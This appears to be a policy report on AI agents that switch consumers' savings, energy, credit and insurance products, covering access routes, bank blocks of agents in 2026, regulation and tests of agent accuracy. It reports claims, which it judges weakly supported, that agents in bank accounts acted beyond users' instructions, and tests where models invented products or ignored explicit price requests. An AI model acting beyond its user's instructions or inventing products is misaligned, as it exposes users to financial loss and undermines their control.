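Households in Ofgem's trials still had to agree to the switch. Automatic switching services removed that step by checking the energy market regularly and moving customers whenever they found a better deal. These services are the closest earlier equivalent to a level 3 AI agent. The consumer website MoneySavingExpert launched its own tool in 2020. Its founder, Martin Lewis, said that people at his roadshows kept asking "can't you just do it for me?"

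Few customers used automatic energy switching services even at the industry's height, when the consultancy Cornwall Insight counted ten firms offering them. *Is energy autoswitching right for you* (Which?, 2020) reported that only 2% of people who switched energy supplier had used such a service. It also warned that these services did not always find the cheapest deal or a supplier with good service. Switchcraft, one of the firms, advertised an average saving of £268, but that figure doesn't show what its customers would have saved by switching on their own.

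The services struggled in 2021, when wholesale energy prices rose sharply. Many small suppliers had sold cheap fixed deals that no longer covered their costs, and they failed. The remaining suppliers withdrew their cheapest tariffs. A price cap limited what suppliers could charge on default tariffs, so these tariffs, which people had been told for years to leave, became some of the best deals available.

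Flipper, an automatic switching service that had charged a membership fee since 2016, then closed because it could no longer save customers money. Utility Week's *Autoswitching service ceases trading* reports that 18,000 of Flipper's customers had been with suppliers that failed. The comparison sites Compare the Market, Uswitch and GoCompare also stopped comparing energy deals for a time.

The failures also exposed a weakness in how these services chose suppliers. An industry expert told Utility Week that users of automatic switching services made up a significant portion of the customers whose suppliers had collapsed. This is plausible, since a program that selects mainly on low prices will tend to pick companies that charge too little to survive. A writer for the personal finance site loveMONEY said one such service moved him to a supplier called Green to save £67 a year, about five months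 before Green failed.

Automatic switching still exists. In its July 2026 response to Ofgem's *Third-Party Intermediaries market review* (2026), Which? (2026) treats it as a current service and asks Ofgem to check whether users understand how the service makes decisions for them. It adds that many users have limited access to independent help with a dispute. The review covers brokers, comparison sites and similar businesses, which the government wants Ofgem to regulate. Ofgem plans to publish the findings this winter.

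### Does less effort lead to more switching?

Help with switching generally leads more of the people who receive it to switch. The savings form raised switching by nine percentage points, compared with one or two for information alone, and the energy trials raised it by 12 to 25 points. The two sets of trials are not directly comparable, because the energy customers stood to save more than twice as much and received several letters. But the larger potential savings probably don't explain the whole difference, since savers with more to gain were not consistently more likely to respond.

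The Current Account Switch Service is the main exception. It saves customers a lot of effort, but only after they have chosen a new account, and the gain from switching is often small. This suggests that an agent would achieve the most by noticing a better deal, choosing it and handling the paperwork, because many customers will stop at any step left to them.

That is a problem for an agent at level 2, which has to ask permission for each switch. Even in Ofgem's most successful trial, about 70% of households did not switch within the trial period. An approval request on a phone is easier to answer than a letter, but also easy to dismiss. However, someone who installs an agent has already shown some interest in using it, whereas the households in the trials had not asked for help.

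Going to level 3 solves the approval problem but may create a sign-up problem, because people have to join an automatic service before it can do anything. In energy, very few did. The FCA's survey found a similar reluctance to let an AI switch products by itself. The customers who would benefit most from full delegation may also be the least likely to set it up.

A trial of an AI agent should therefore count everyone who was offered it, not just those who used it. Researchers could offer an agent to a random half of a bank's savers and compare the interest each half earned over two years, after fees and losses from mistakes. Two years would be long enough for introductory rates to expire, so researchers could also see whether the agent kept its users on good rates.

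### From energy to credit and insurance

Energy is unusually easy to switch. The gas and electricity are the same whoever sells them, the switch doesn't interrupt supply, and suppliers compete mostly on price and service. Savings accounts are fairly similar to energy in this respect, because deposit insurance protects most savers if a bank fails and the bank has little reason to turn their money away. The energy results are therefore encouraging for the saver with £10,000, although she would have to pass an identity check that energy customers don't face.

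Insurance is harder to compare because the price depends on the customer. The websites Brown and Goolsbee studied handled this by asking for personal details first. But they covered only term life policies, which are easy to compare, and left out whole life policies, which vary more. Car and home policies fall somewhere in between. They can differ in their exclusions or in the share of each claim the customer pays, so an agent that switched to the lowest price every year could leave its user with worse cover.

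With credit, the lender also has to accept the customer. Information alone seems to do little for borrowers. Adams and colleagues cite one field experiment in Mexico in which telling credit card borrowers about the rates on other cards had no noticeable effect, and another in which clearer disclosure to high-risk borrowers had very little effect. The Chicago mortgage offer got a better response, perhaps because the borrowers knew they would not be rejected. An agent could give its user that reassurance only if lenders let it check in advance whether they would accept the user.

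Energy is becoming a less uniform product as more households choose smart tariffs, whose prices change with the time of day. The best deal then depends on when a household uses power and whether it is willing to change its habits. Which? reports that tools for comparing these tariffs have been slow to appear. Suppliers publish their prices in different formats, many customers don't know what type of tariff they are on, and the tariff names recorded by smart meters can be out of date. Companies may also be wary of promising a saving that depends on how the customer behaves. An agent faces much the same difficulties with insurance and loans.

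## How does an agent get into an account, and may the bank keep it out?

In Ofgem's energy trials, suppliers passed each household's details to the service that handled the switch, but banks don't do this for AI agents. An agent that does more than advise needs to read the saver's old account and move her £10,000, and some routes only let it read the account. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Steps of a switch it allows | What the old bank sees | How the customer ends it |
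|---|---|---|---|
| Credential sharing or browser control | Nearly all of them | A login with the right password | She changes the password or ends the session |
| Open-banking data link | Reading the old account, monitoring | A request from a named company | She withdraws permission at the bank or in the app |
| Payment initiation | Moving the money | A request from a licensed firm, with payee and amount | She cancels any standing permission, but past payments stand |
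| Official switching service | Moving regular payments and the balance, closing the old account | An instruction from the new bank | The agent has no access to end |
| Signed permission for an agent | Whatever the permission lists | Which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits | She revokes the permission |

On every route, the new bank's identity check generally stays with the human, who may have to photograph her passport and scan her face.

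### Logging in as the customer

Credential sharing means giving an agent your username and password so that it can log in as you. The saver stores her password with the agent, which opens the bank's website in a browser and enters it. If the bank texts her a code or asks her to approve the login in its app, she supplies the code or approves the login. The agent can then see every page and press every button that she can. Alternatively, she can log in herself and let the agent take over the browser window. The agent then has the same access until the session ends, but never gets her password.

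This route works at almost any bank, because the bank doesn't have to build anything. But the customer can't give the agent less power than she has. Even if she tells it only to check her interest rate, the bank doesn't know about that limit and can't enforce it. She can lock the agent out later by changing her password, but that won't recover data it has already copied.

Some major AI companies have policies against logging in to banks with customers' credentials, and certain popular tools decline when asked, according to FDX's (2026) recap of a July webinar. FDX, the Financial Data Exchange, is an industry body that sets technical standards for sharing account data in North America. Open-source tools can still log in this way. Banks told FDX that this traffic is rising and is harder to detect than older "screen scraping", in which companies ran software in the cloud to copy data from many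 customers' bank pages. An agent on a customer's own laptop opens one account from a familiar machine, so its activity looks much more like the customer's.

An agent can do less with a customer's login details in the UK and the EU, where banks must ask for a second proof of identity for most online payments. An agent that has only the password would have to wait for the customer to approve a transfer on her phone.

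### Reading an account with the bank's agreement

Open banking is a set of rules and technical interfaces through which a customer can let a third party read account data or start payments. To let an agent read an account, the customer chooses her bank inside the app, which typically sends her to the bank's own website or app. She logs in, chooses which accounts to share and agrees. The bank then issues a token, a long code that lets the company holding it fetch data from those accounts only. The agent gets read-only access and never handles her password.

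ChatGPT, Claude and Muse all read accounts in this or a similar way. The data can also help a consumer apply for a new product. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra's AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* describes a borrower whose credit score is slightly too low for a loan. An agent built by Sierra, an AI customer service company, can ask to see the borrower's income and spending, then continue the application in the same conversation. A loan officer used to check those figures by hand. Sierra's agent works for the lender, but a borrower's own agent could in principle share the same data with several lenders.

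The bank knows which company is asking for the data, but often doesn't know where the data goes next. FDX explains that one firm may own the app, another may own the tool that fetches the data, and a third may own the AI model that reads it. A budgeting app that has used a data link for years may start sending transaction data to an outside AI model, and the bank may not notice any change.

That also makes permission harder to withdraw completely. The saver can stop sharing new data with a few taps, but her old transactions may remain in a chat history, in the agent's memory of her finances or in the data used to train a model. FDX lists this as an unsolved problem and asks whether a company can still "delete" data once a model has processed it.

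### Moving money and closing the old account

Payment initiation lets a licensed firm ask the customer's bank to send money. The bank shows her the payee and the amount, she approves the payment in its app, and the bank sends it. This works well for an agent at level 2 because the customer's approval goes straight to the bank, which knows exactly what she approved.

Britain's largest banks also have to support "sweeping", which comes close to level 3. The customer authorises repeated transfers between her own accounts, up to limits she sets, and doesn't have to approve each one. An agent working with a licensed firm could use this to move spare cash from her current account into savings every month. Her £10,000 is harder to move because it is already in a savings account, and open-banking payments often don't work from those. She would probably have to move it to her current account first.

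Most banks in North America haven't built a way for outside firms to act on a customer's account, apart from a few special partnerships, according to FDX. A US saver can often still move her money by opening an account at a new bank and asking that bank to collect the money from her old account by direct debit. No agent then has to enter the old account.

Britain's Current Account Switch Service also works through the new bank. An agent could pick the new account and fill in the application, and the service would complete the switch. It covers only current accounts. Savers can transfer a cash ISA by applying to the new provider, but there is no equivalent for ordinary savings accounts.

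### A permission that the agent carries

Engineers are now designing protocols that let an agent identify itself and prove what its user has allowed. The saver might approve a permission to open one easy-access account paying at least 4% and move up to £10,000 into it before 31 December. Her device adds a digital signature, a code that only her private key can produce. The agent sends the bank this permission and its own identification. The bank uses her public key to check that she signed the permission and that nobody has altered it. It then checks each request against the permission's limits, so it would refuse a request to move £12,000.

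Payments companies have gone furthest with this idea. American Banker's *What banks need to know about Google's AI agent protocol* describes the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google developed with Mastercard, American Express, PayPal and others. The protocol connects users, merchants and payments, so it suits shopping better than opening a savings account. Open Banking Tracker's *Banks with MCP Servers* lists Griffin, a British bank with a trial interface that lets AI agents open accounts as well as make payments. But Griffin mainly supplies banking services to other companies, so most savers could not use it directly.

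The signature proves that the saver approved certain words, but she may have misunderstood them. At FDX's webinar, Ankit Agarwal of the agent payments company Skyfire called permissions based on a user's stated intent "dubious", because meanings drift over a long conversation. The saver might say "find me something better" and, ten messages later, find that the agent has treated this as consent to a one-year fixed term. Nate Soffio of the identity company Prove suggested clearly marking the moment when a chat becomes an authorised action.

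### The blocks of October 2026

The large banks began to respond publicly about five weeks after Meta launched Muse. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" into customer accounts. A spokesperson told Hong that JPMorgan stops agents it detects using customers' banking credentials. The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking.

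Bank of America followed the next day, telling CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that the bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account. She adds that Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in or carry out transactions, though customers can give certain open-banking providers read-only access.

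On 22 October, Madison Mills of Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that large US banks had found unvetted agents inside customer accounts, and that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Agents had also contacted bank call centres. Her sources said Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents. Mills also reported that most banks already allowed read-only access or were moving towards it.

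These reports rest largely on unnamed sources and don't give the number of accounts or agents involved. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

The word "unauthorised" also caused some confusion, because in many cases it meant that the bank had not approved the agent, although the customer had. Madison Mills herself told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that many cases would be customers giving an agent their username or password. This is plausible because Muse and open-source agents can use stored passwords, and several banks have publicly objected to the practice.

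The claim that agents exceeded their instructions has much weaker support. A bank sees what an agent does in the account, but usually not what the user told it to do. Madison Mills's own sources said that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. A bank could learn of a mismatch if a customer complained, but Mills doesn't describe any such complaint.

Meta declined to tell Hong what would happen to Muse's financial help if more banks restricted agents. It pointed instead to Poppy, a protocol it is developing with Sierra. Poppy is meant to cover how a personal agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and deals with a company, for tasks from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage. Beliūnas (2026) writes in the newsletter article *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that some of the banks blocking agents are helping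 to design Meta's official way for agents to get in, and that banks are negotiating to sell access to agents. He also lists the broker Charles Schwab among the firms with restrictions.

Wells Fargo took a slightly different approach and wrote its new terms, which took effect on 24 November, expecting customers to use outside AI tools. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) warns customers that the bank may treat requests from such a tool as their own, which could affect who bears a loss. The bank also reserves the right to block certain tools. None of the October and November changes created a supported way for an outside agent to move money, though Wells Fargo's terms come closest to tolerating it.

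### Are the banks protecting customers or themselves?

Banks have a good security argument for keeping agents out, because a helpful switch looks a lot like a theft. A thief with a stolen password and an agent with a shared one both log in correctly, and both may send a large sum to an account the customer has never paid before. Many banks are also poorly equipped to tell the two apart. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* quotes a banking consultant, Meena Athinathan, who blames ageing systems that check identity only at login and rules that limit how freely banks can share fraud warnings. When something goes wrong, customers often turn to their bank first, even if the agent caused the problem.

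Supporters of agents can reply that the same banks profit from inertia. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* names deposits and credit cards as the two sources of bank revenue most exposed to agents, because both depend heavily on customers staying put. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products. With read-only access, an agent can tell a saver that she is earning too little, but it can't move her savings, which is the step that would cost her bank money.

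The two motives are hard to separate because they lead to the same policy. Suppose software logs in to 1,000 accounts that each hold £10,000. Thieves make 10 of the logins and take everything, while agents make the other 990 and move the money to accounts paying three percentage points more. The thieves take £100,000, and the other customers earn £297,000 more interest over a year. Customers as a group are better off, even if they bear the whole loss. But the bank loses £9.9 million of cheap deposits and may have to refund the stolen money too, so it would want to block all 1,000 logins.

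If there were 30 thieves or more, the thefts would outweigh the extra interest, and a block would be better for customers too. Whether a block helps customers therefore depends heavily on the share of automated logins that are fraudulent, and the banks gave no figure for it in their public statements in October. In this example, the bank must also let in everyone or no one. If agents identified themselves, it could let in the 990 and keep out most of the thieves.

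A saver whose agent is blocked can still move her money by logging in herself, or by opening an account elsewhere and having the new bank collect the balance. But as the British savings trials showed, even a little paperwork puts many customers off, so a bank that makes its customers do the last step themselves will probably keep many of them.

How banks treat agents they can recognise will be better evidence of the banks' motives. A bank that mainly fears theft should welcome a protocol that identifies agents and limits what they can do. If it still refused those agents, or charged so much that switching no longer saved customers money, the security argument would look weak. Lawyers already expect agents to test the limits of consumer-protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

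### The American right to data

US law gives consumers a right to their financial data, but it provides much less guidance on letting software act for them. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law after the 2008 crisis, entitles them to electronic information about their own financial products. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote a detailed rule to implement this. According to America's Credit Unions' *CFPB seeks input to revise open banking rule*, the rule would make institutions with more than $850 million in assets share certain data with third parties that the customer has authorised. It would generally ban them from charging for this. Even in full force, the rule would not require a bank to let an agent log in with a password or move money.

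The rule is not in full force. Courts had already delayed the first compliance date to 30 June 2026, and in August 2025 the CFPB said it intended to extend the dates further (Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*). In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule (Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*).

By then the CFPB had decided to rewrite it. The bureau asked for comments on whether banks should be able to charge fees and on who counts as a consumer's authorised representative. The second issue could matter more for AI agents, because a narrow definition might exclude some agent suppliers altogether. By 6 August 2026, the CFPB had sent a new proposal to the White House for review but had not made the text public. The review normally takes up to 90 days and comes before publication and public comment (Consumer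 Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026)).

Most of the argument has been about fees. Banks say that secure interfaces are expensive to run and that section 1033 doesn't forbid them from recovering reasonable costs. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that one option the CFPB was considering in June would let a bank charge after answering a certain number of requests for free. JPMorgan and Plaid had already agreed by contract on pricing for data access in September 2025.

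A charge per request would affect agents more than older apps, because agents check accounts often. If an agent checked four accounts once a day at two cents per request, the fees would come to about $29 a year, roughly what a saver would gain by moving $1,000 to an account that pays three percentage points more. If it checked once a week, the fees would fall to about $4, and a free allowance might cover all of that. The size and design of the fee therefore matter more than whether there is one. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expect either banks or technology companies to sue over the fee structure.

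### Access laws in the UK, the EU and Australia

British banks have much less freedom to refuse access. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a customer can use a licensed firm to read her payment accounts or start payments from them. The bank can't require a contract with that firm, so access is in practice free. It can refuse the firm only if it has justified and documented reasons to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the FCA. An AI company would need a licence or a licensed partner. These rules don't protect an agent that logs in as the customer.

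These rules cover payment accounts, mainly current accounts and credit cards. They don't cover mortgages, insurance or many savings accounts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 could fill that gap. It gives ministers "smart data" powers to make firms in other markets share customer data and to let authorised third parties act for the customer. But ministers must first make separate regulations for each market, setting out which firms must take part and what they may charge.

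A 2015 EU directive sets similar rules for payment accounts. The European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a replacement in November 2025. The new rules would give customers a dashboard at their bank where they can see and withdraw the permissions they have granted. Because these rules have a long transition period, the 2015 directive still governs access in December 2026.

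A separate 2023 EU proposal on financial data access would extend data sharing to savings, mortgages, investments and many kinds of insurance. It would grant only read access, and providers could charge reasonable compensation for it. Negotiators had not agreed on a final text by the end of 2025. Some governments wanted to exclude the largest technology platforms, which could prevent Meta and Google from using the system for their own agents.

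Australia has the most direct law on acting on a customer's account. Since 2020, its Consumer Data Right has let customers share bank data with accredited firms. A 2024 law extended the system to "action initiation", which lets an accredited firm instruct a provider to do something for the customer, such as make a payment or open an account. The provider must follow the instruction if it normally does the same for customers who ask directly, and it can't charge more because the request came through an intermediary.

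So far the law is mostly a framework. A minister first has to declare which kinds of action it covers, and detailed rules must follow. The government had made no such declaration for banking by the end of 2025. Until it does, an Australian agent can use the system to find the saver a better account but not to move her money there.

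## How well do AI agents choose financial products?

Once an agent can reach the saver's account, how much she gains depends on the new account it picks.

### What a good choice requires

The account with the highest advertised rate can be the wrong choice. Suppose a saver has £10,000, and one bank offers 4.6% for a year, then 2% after a bonus expires, while another pays a steady 4%. Ignoring compound interest, she would earn £660 over two years in the first account and £800 in the second. But if her agent moved the money to the steady account when the bonus ended, she would earn £860. The best choice depends on whether she will still be using the agent in a year.

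The best choice of savings account also depends on the size of the balance, because British deposit insurance covers only up to £120,000 per person at each authorised bank. Some brands share an authorisation, and therefore a single limit. Someone who put £200,000 into the top-paying account would leave £80,000 uninsured. Moving that £80,000 to a separately authorised bank that paid 0.1 percentage points less would cost only £80 a year in interest.

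Tax can also change the ranking. The saver would earn £400 a year at 4%, which is within the £1,000 of interest that a basic-rate taxpayer can receive tax-free. A taxpayer in the top band has no allowance and would keep £220 of the £400, so she would do better with a cash ISA paying 3%, which would earn her £300 tax-free.

Choosing loans and insurance requires more information about the customer. A British lender need only give its advertised "representative" rate to about half of the customers it accepts, so the agent needs to find out what the lender would charge this borrower. With insurance, the agent has to compare cover as well as price.

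### How accurate are the answers?

In a 2026 test, Which? asked five popular AI tools for the best savings rates on the market. ChatGPT invented a product, Copilot gave inaccurate rates, and the other three failed to identify the best rates.

This was one of 15 personal finance questions that Which? put to the free versions of the tools. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. An earlier test, in late 2025, used 40 questions that also covered law, health and travel. The table shows the results of both tests, with the 2025 scores taken from TechRound's report.

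| Tool | Accuracy, 2026 | Overall score, 2026 | Overall score, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| Copilot | 66% | 66% | 68% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 63% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 60% | 64% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | Not tested | 55% |

The questions differed, so the lower scores in 2026 don't show that the tools got worse. An accuracy score of 58% also doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong, because an answer could earn part of the 20 marks.

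The tools did best on questions with stable answers, such as how equity release works. They had more trouble with facts that change over time or differ between countries. Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When the researchers asked about travel insurance without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave information that didn't apply to British customers. In its submission to the Mills review, Which? (2026) reported similar problems in the late 2025 test, including wrong advice on ISA allowances.

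Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. OpenAI said that its own testing with web search turned on gave different results from those Which? described. This is plausible, and web search would matter a lot for savings rates, because a model without it can only give old rates from its training data. Which? also doesn't say which model each free tool used. OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.5 in its reply, but has since replaced it with its GPT-6 models.

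Raconteur reports that another 2026 test, by the comparison and research site PsyFi Money, ranked ChatGPT first for relevance and for following regulation. ChatGPT came joint last in the Which? test. Because the rankings conflict, they deserve little weight, but both tests found flaws in every tool.

An agent that finds the right product still has to apply its terms correctly. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on this with 1,800 questions drawn from 27 real credit card agreements. When GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and the downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B wrote short programs to do the sums, each got within 5% of the right answer about 79% of the time, and within 0.2% about 72% of the time.

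The researchers examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B and found that 70% applied the wrong formula or rule and 54% missed a condition, while only 14% contained a calculation error. One agreement, for example, set the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever was greater. On a balance of $500, 2% is $10, so the customer must pay $15. An agent that missed the $15 minimum would pay $10, and the customer could face a late fee. Errors often involved small balances and late-payment penalties, which are more likely to affect people with little money. OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

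AI models vary widely in how accurately they answer life insurance questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports accuracy of 50% to 94% for closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and 0% to 28% for open models, which anyone can download. Consumers who build their own agents on open models therefore have reason to be wary of letting them choose a policy.

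The FCA's *Money Talks* (May 2025) tested AI guidance on cash savings against a website's FAQs. It was published before the current agents reached the market, so it provides little evidence about them.

### How agents choose from a list

These tests mostly involved requests for information. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) instead used a mock online shop to study how agents choose one product from several. Each page showed eight versions of an ordinary product, such as toothpaste or an office lamp, in two rows of four. The agent looked at a screenshot of the page and bought one version for a user who had stated no particular requirements.

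In each trial, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also gave some products labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the changes were random, the researchers could tell how much each one affected the agent's choice. They ran between 3,700 and 4,000 trials with each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since superseded all three.

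To measure the effects, they gave each product a score, U, that depended on its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and underlying appeal. The chance that an agent picks product j is then:

chance of j = exp(U of j) ÷ sum of exp(U) over all eight products

A change that adds b to a product's score multiplies its odds of being selected by exp(b). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being selected has odds of 1 to 9, so the label would raise its chance to 24.3%. The table shows how several changes would affect such a product. The price row applies the same formula to the researchers' price estimates.

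| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but a label from the shop affected their choices far more than a 10% discount did. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price rise of only 17%.

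Agents sometimes passed over a product that was clearly the best buy. They explained its low price as a display error or a temporary discount, or said the price difference was too small to matter. The researchers report that newer models do better when one option is obviously best, but that a product's position still strongly affects their choices.

Instructions helped with some of these problems. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened its effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agents were also told to prioritise price, a 10% price cut raised the odds of selection by 81% to 165%, compared with about 20% before, and the "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its influence. Some position bias remained. It also persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list, which is closer to how an agent would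 receive data directly from a comparison service.

After Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the researchers repeated part of the experiment. The products were the same, but the agent's most frequent choice changed to a different brand for both office lamps and toilet paper. The preview version was slightly less likely to choose products in the top row, while the final version was more likely to choose them. In a later poster from the project, which covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, position effects still differ between models.

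People also respond to labels and layout, but apparently much less than AI agents do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models and 30 people choose between the same pairs of similar products. A higher rating made people about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 62 points for GPT-5. Persuasive lines, such as one calling a product a best seller, raised the likelihood by 10 points for people and 37 for Claude Sonnet 4.

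A strong reaction to a difference in price or rating can be reasonable. When two products had equal ratings, GPT-5 was 76 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper one, and most shoppers would probably want that. It is more worrying that a small gap in price or rating was often enough to change the agents' choice, while a much larger gap had little additional effect.

### Does this apply to accounts and loans?

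The bias towards certain positions and labels probably carries over to financial products. Comparison sites and search results also show these in ranked lists, often with badges, and the bias appeared across many kinds of goods, in both web pages and plain text.

Recommendation labels should do less damage when an agent chooses a savings account. The value of an insured account comes mostly from its rate, tax treatment and withdrawal terms, and an agent can calculate most of this. The quality of a lamp is partly a matter of taste, so a shop's recommendation is a reasonable clue when the user has given no others. Savers can also state a clear goal, which greatly reduced the influence of labels in the experiments. If the top ten accounts on a list pay between 3.8% and 4%, choosing the worst of them costs someone with £10,000 in savings only £20 a year.

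An agent told to prioritise price may rank loans by the wrong price, because the borrower may not get the advertised rate. Agents probably do worst with insurance. A policy's quality is hard to judge before a claim, so an agent has more reason to rely on star ratings and labels. It could also choose a policy with an important exclusion because the premium is slightly lower.

Model updates would cause a different problem in finance, because an agent at level 3 keeps reviewing its earlier choices. If an update changed how it ranks accounts, it might move the saver's money again even though no bank had changed its rates. Requiring each switch to gain her at least £50 a year would prevent most of these moves.

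### Errors that better models may not fix

Some products are hard for any agent to compare. A building society may offer an account only to local people or existing members, and lenders and insurers often quote a firm price only after the customer gives their details. Some firms stay off comparison sites. A more capable model would still lack these prices, although it could tell the user which parts of the market it hadn't checked.

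Another problem is that an agent may infer preferences the user never stated. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 13 models and 32 invented users, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The models recommended products from fixed catalogues, including 200 American health insurance plans that cost between $85 and $1,350 a month. For identical requests, the plans Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost on average $284 a month more than those it recommended to poor users. For GPT-5.5, the gap was $122.

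Some of this could be good personalisation, and the researchers accept that wealthier people may prefer better products. But the wealthy users tended to get plans with lower deductibles (the amount a customer pays before the insurance starts). Wealthy people can afford a high deductible more easily than poor people, so they have less need to pay extra to avoid one.

Some agents also went against explicit requests. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A saver would therefore be wise to ask for "instant access and at least 4%" rather than "a good rate".

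Withholding information from the models was less reliable. Blocking users' financial details removed most of the gap, but blocking their employment details raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171, apparently because the model then relied more on the financial details. Models could also infer wealth from a user's emails.

Agents can also give too much weight to a stated preference. In experiments by Cherep and colleagues, an agent told that the user was on a tight budget, or that she valued high ratings, largely ignored everything else. A saver who stresses the interest rate might therefore end up in a fixed-term account even though she needs the money in spring. Follow-up questions could prevent some of these errors, and current assistants do ask them. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked about salary, but only three also asked about the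 deposit.

The last problem is that when a model doesn't know a fact, it may make one up instead of leaving the question unanswered. ChatGPT's invented savings product is an example. In the experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues, Gemini models sometimes recommended products with made-up catalogue numbers, although they had access to the real catalogue. For health insurance, fewer than half of Gemini 3 Flash's completed trials passed a check for made-up numbers, so the researchers left out its results. All the GPT and Claude models passed often enough to be included, as did the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows that a newer model isn't always less likely to make things up.

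The risk depends on how often an agent lacks a fact and how often it then guesses. Suppose two agents each check the withdrawal terms of 100 accounts. One can't find the terms for 10 accounts and makes them up for 60% of those, while the other can't find them for 50 and makes them up for 12% of those. Both would invent terms for six accounts.

### Are the alternatives any better?

An agent can often easily do better than an unaided consumer. The saver has left her money at 1% for years, so an agent that missed the best account and chose one paying 3.6% would still earn her an extra £260 a year.

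The same seems to be true of broader financial advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending, saving and investing. They sent the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated people following its answers throughout their lives. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many of the real respondents, at all ages, had saved little. The advice also favoured diversified share funds over individual shares and crypto. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

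However, the advice relied on round numbers and simple rules, and it led people who lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid this. Requests from men also led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than requests from women, partly because the model recommended that men put more into shares. About a third of the gender difference in recommendations of diversified share funds remained when the researchers changed only the stated gender in a request. The rest came from differences in what men and women wrote. The simulation also assumed that people would follow the model's advice, but the savers who ignored their letters give some reason to doubt this.

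A comparison site is harder for an AI agent to beat. It gets prices from providers, so it is unlikely to list an account that doesn't exist, and it would probably have done better than all five chatbots on Which?'s savings question. But it usually lacks information about what the saver earns now or when she will need the money. An agent that takes its prices from a comparison site could combine them with information about the saver, though it would also inherit the site's gaps in coverage and any bias from commissions.

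Human advisers can ask better questions and check a customer's circumstances, but few people use them. Mills puts the share of British consumers who take traditional financial advice at 9%, while about 26% trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. An adviser's fee could easily exceed the £300 a year that the saver stands to gain. Advisers can also give poor advice, and some have conflicts of interest, according to research reviewed by Choukhmane and colleagues. In one study they cite, AI models adjusted their recommendations to a person's attitude to risk far more than professional advisers and ordinary people did, but the models' answers also varied a lot at random.

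The saver may not notice a bad recommendation, whichever source she uses. Which? cites research that found people preferred legal advice written by AI to advice written by lawyers, partly because it was shorter and simpler. Other studies have found significant errors in AI legal advice, and fluent writing makes them hard for a layperson to detect. Financial advice may well have the same problem. If so, asking the user to approve each switch is a weak check on the agent's choice.

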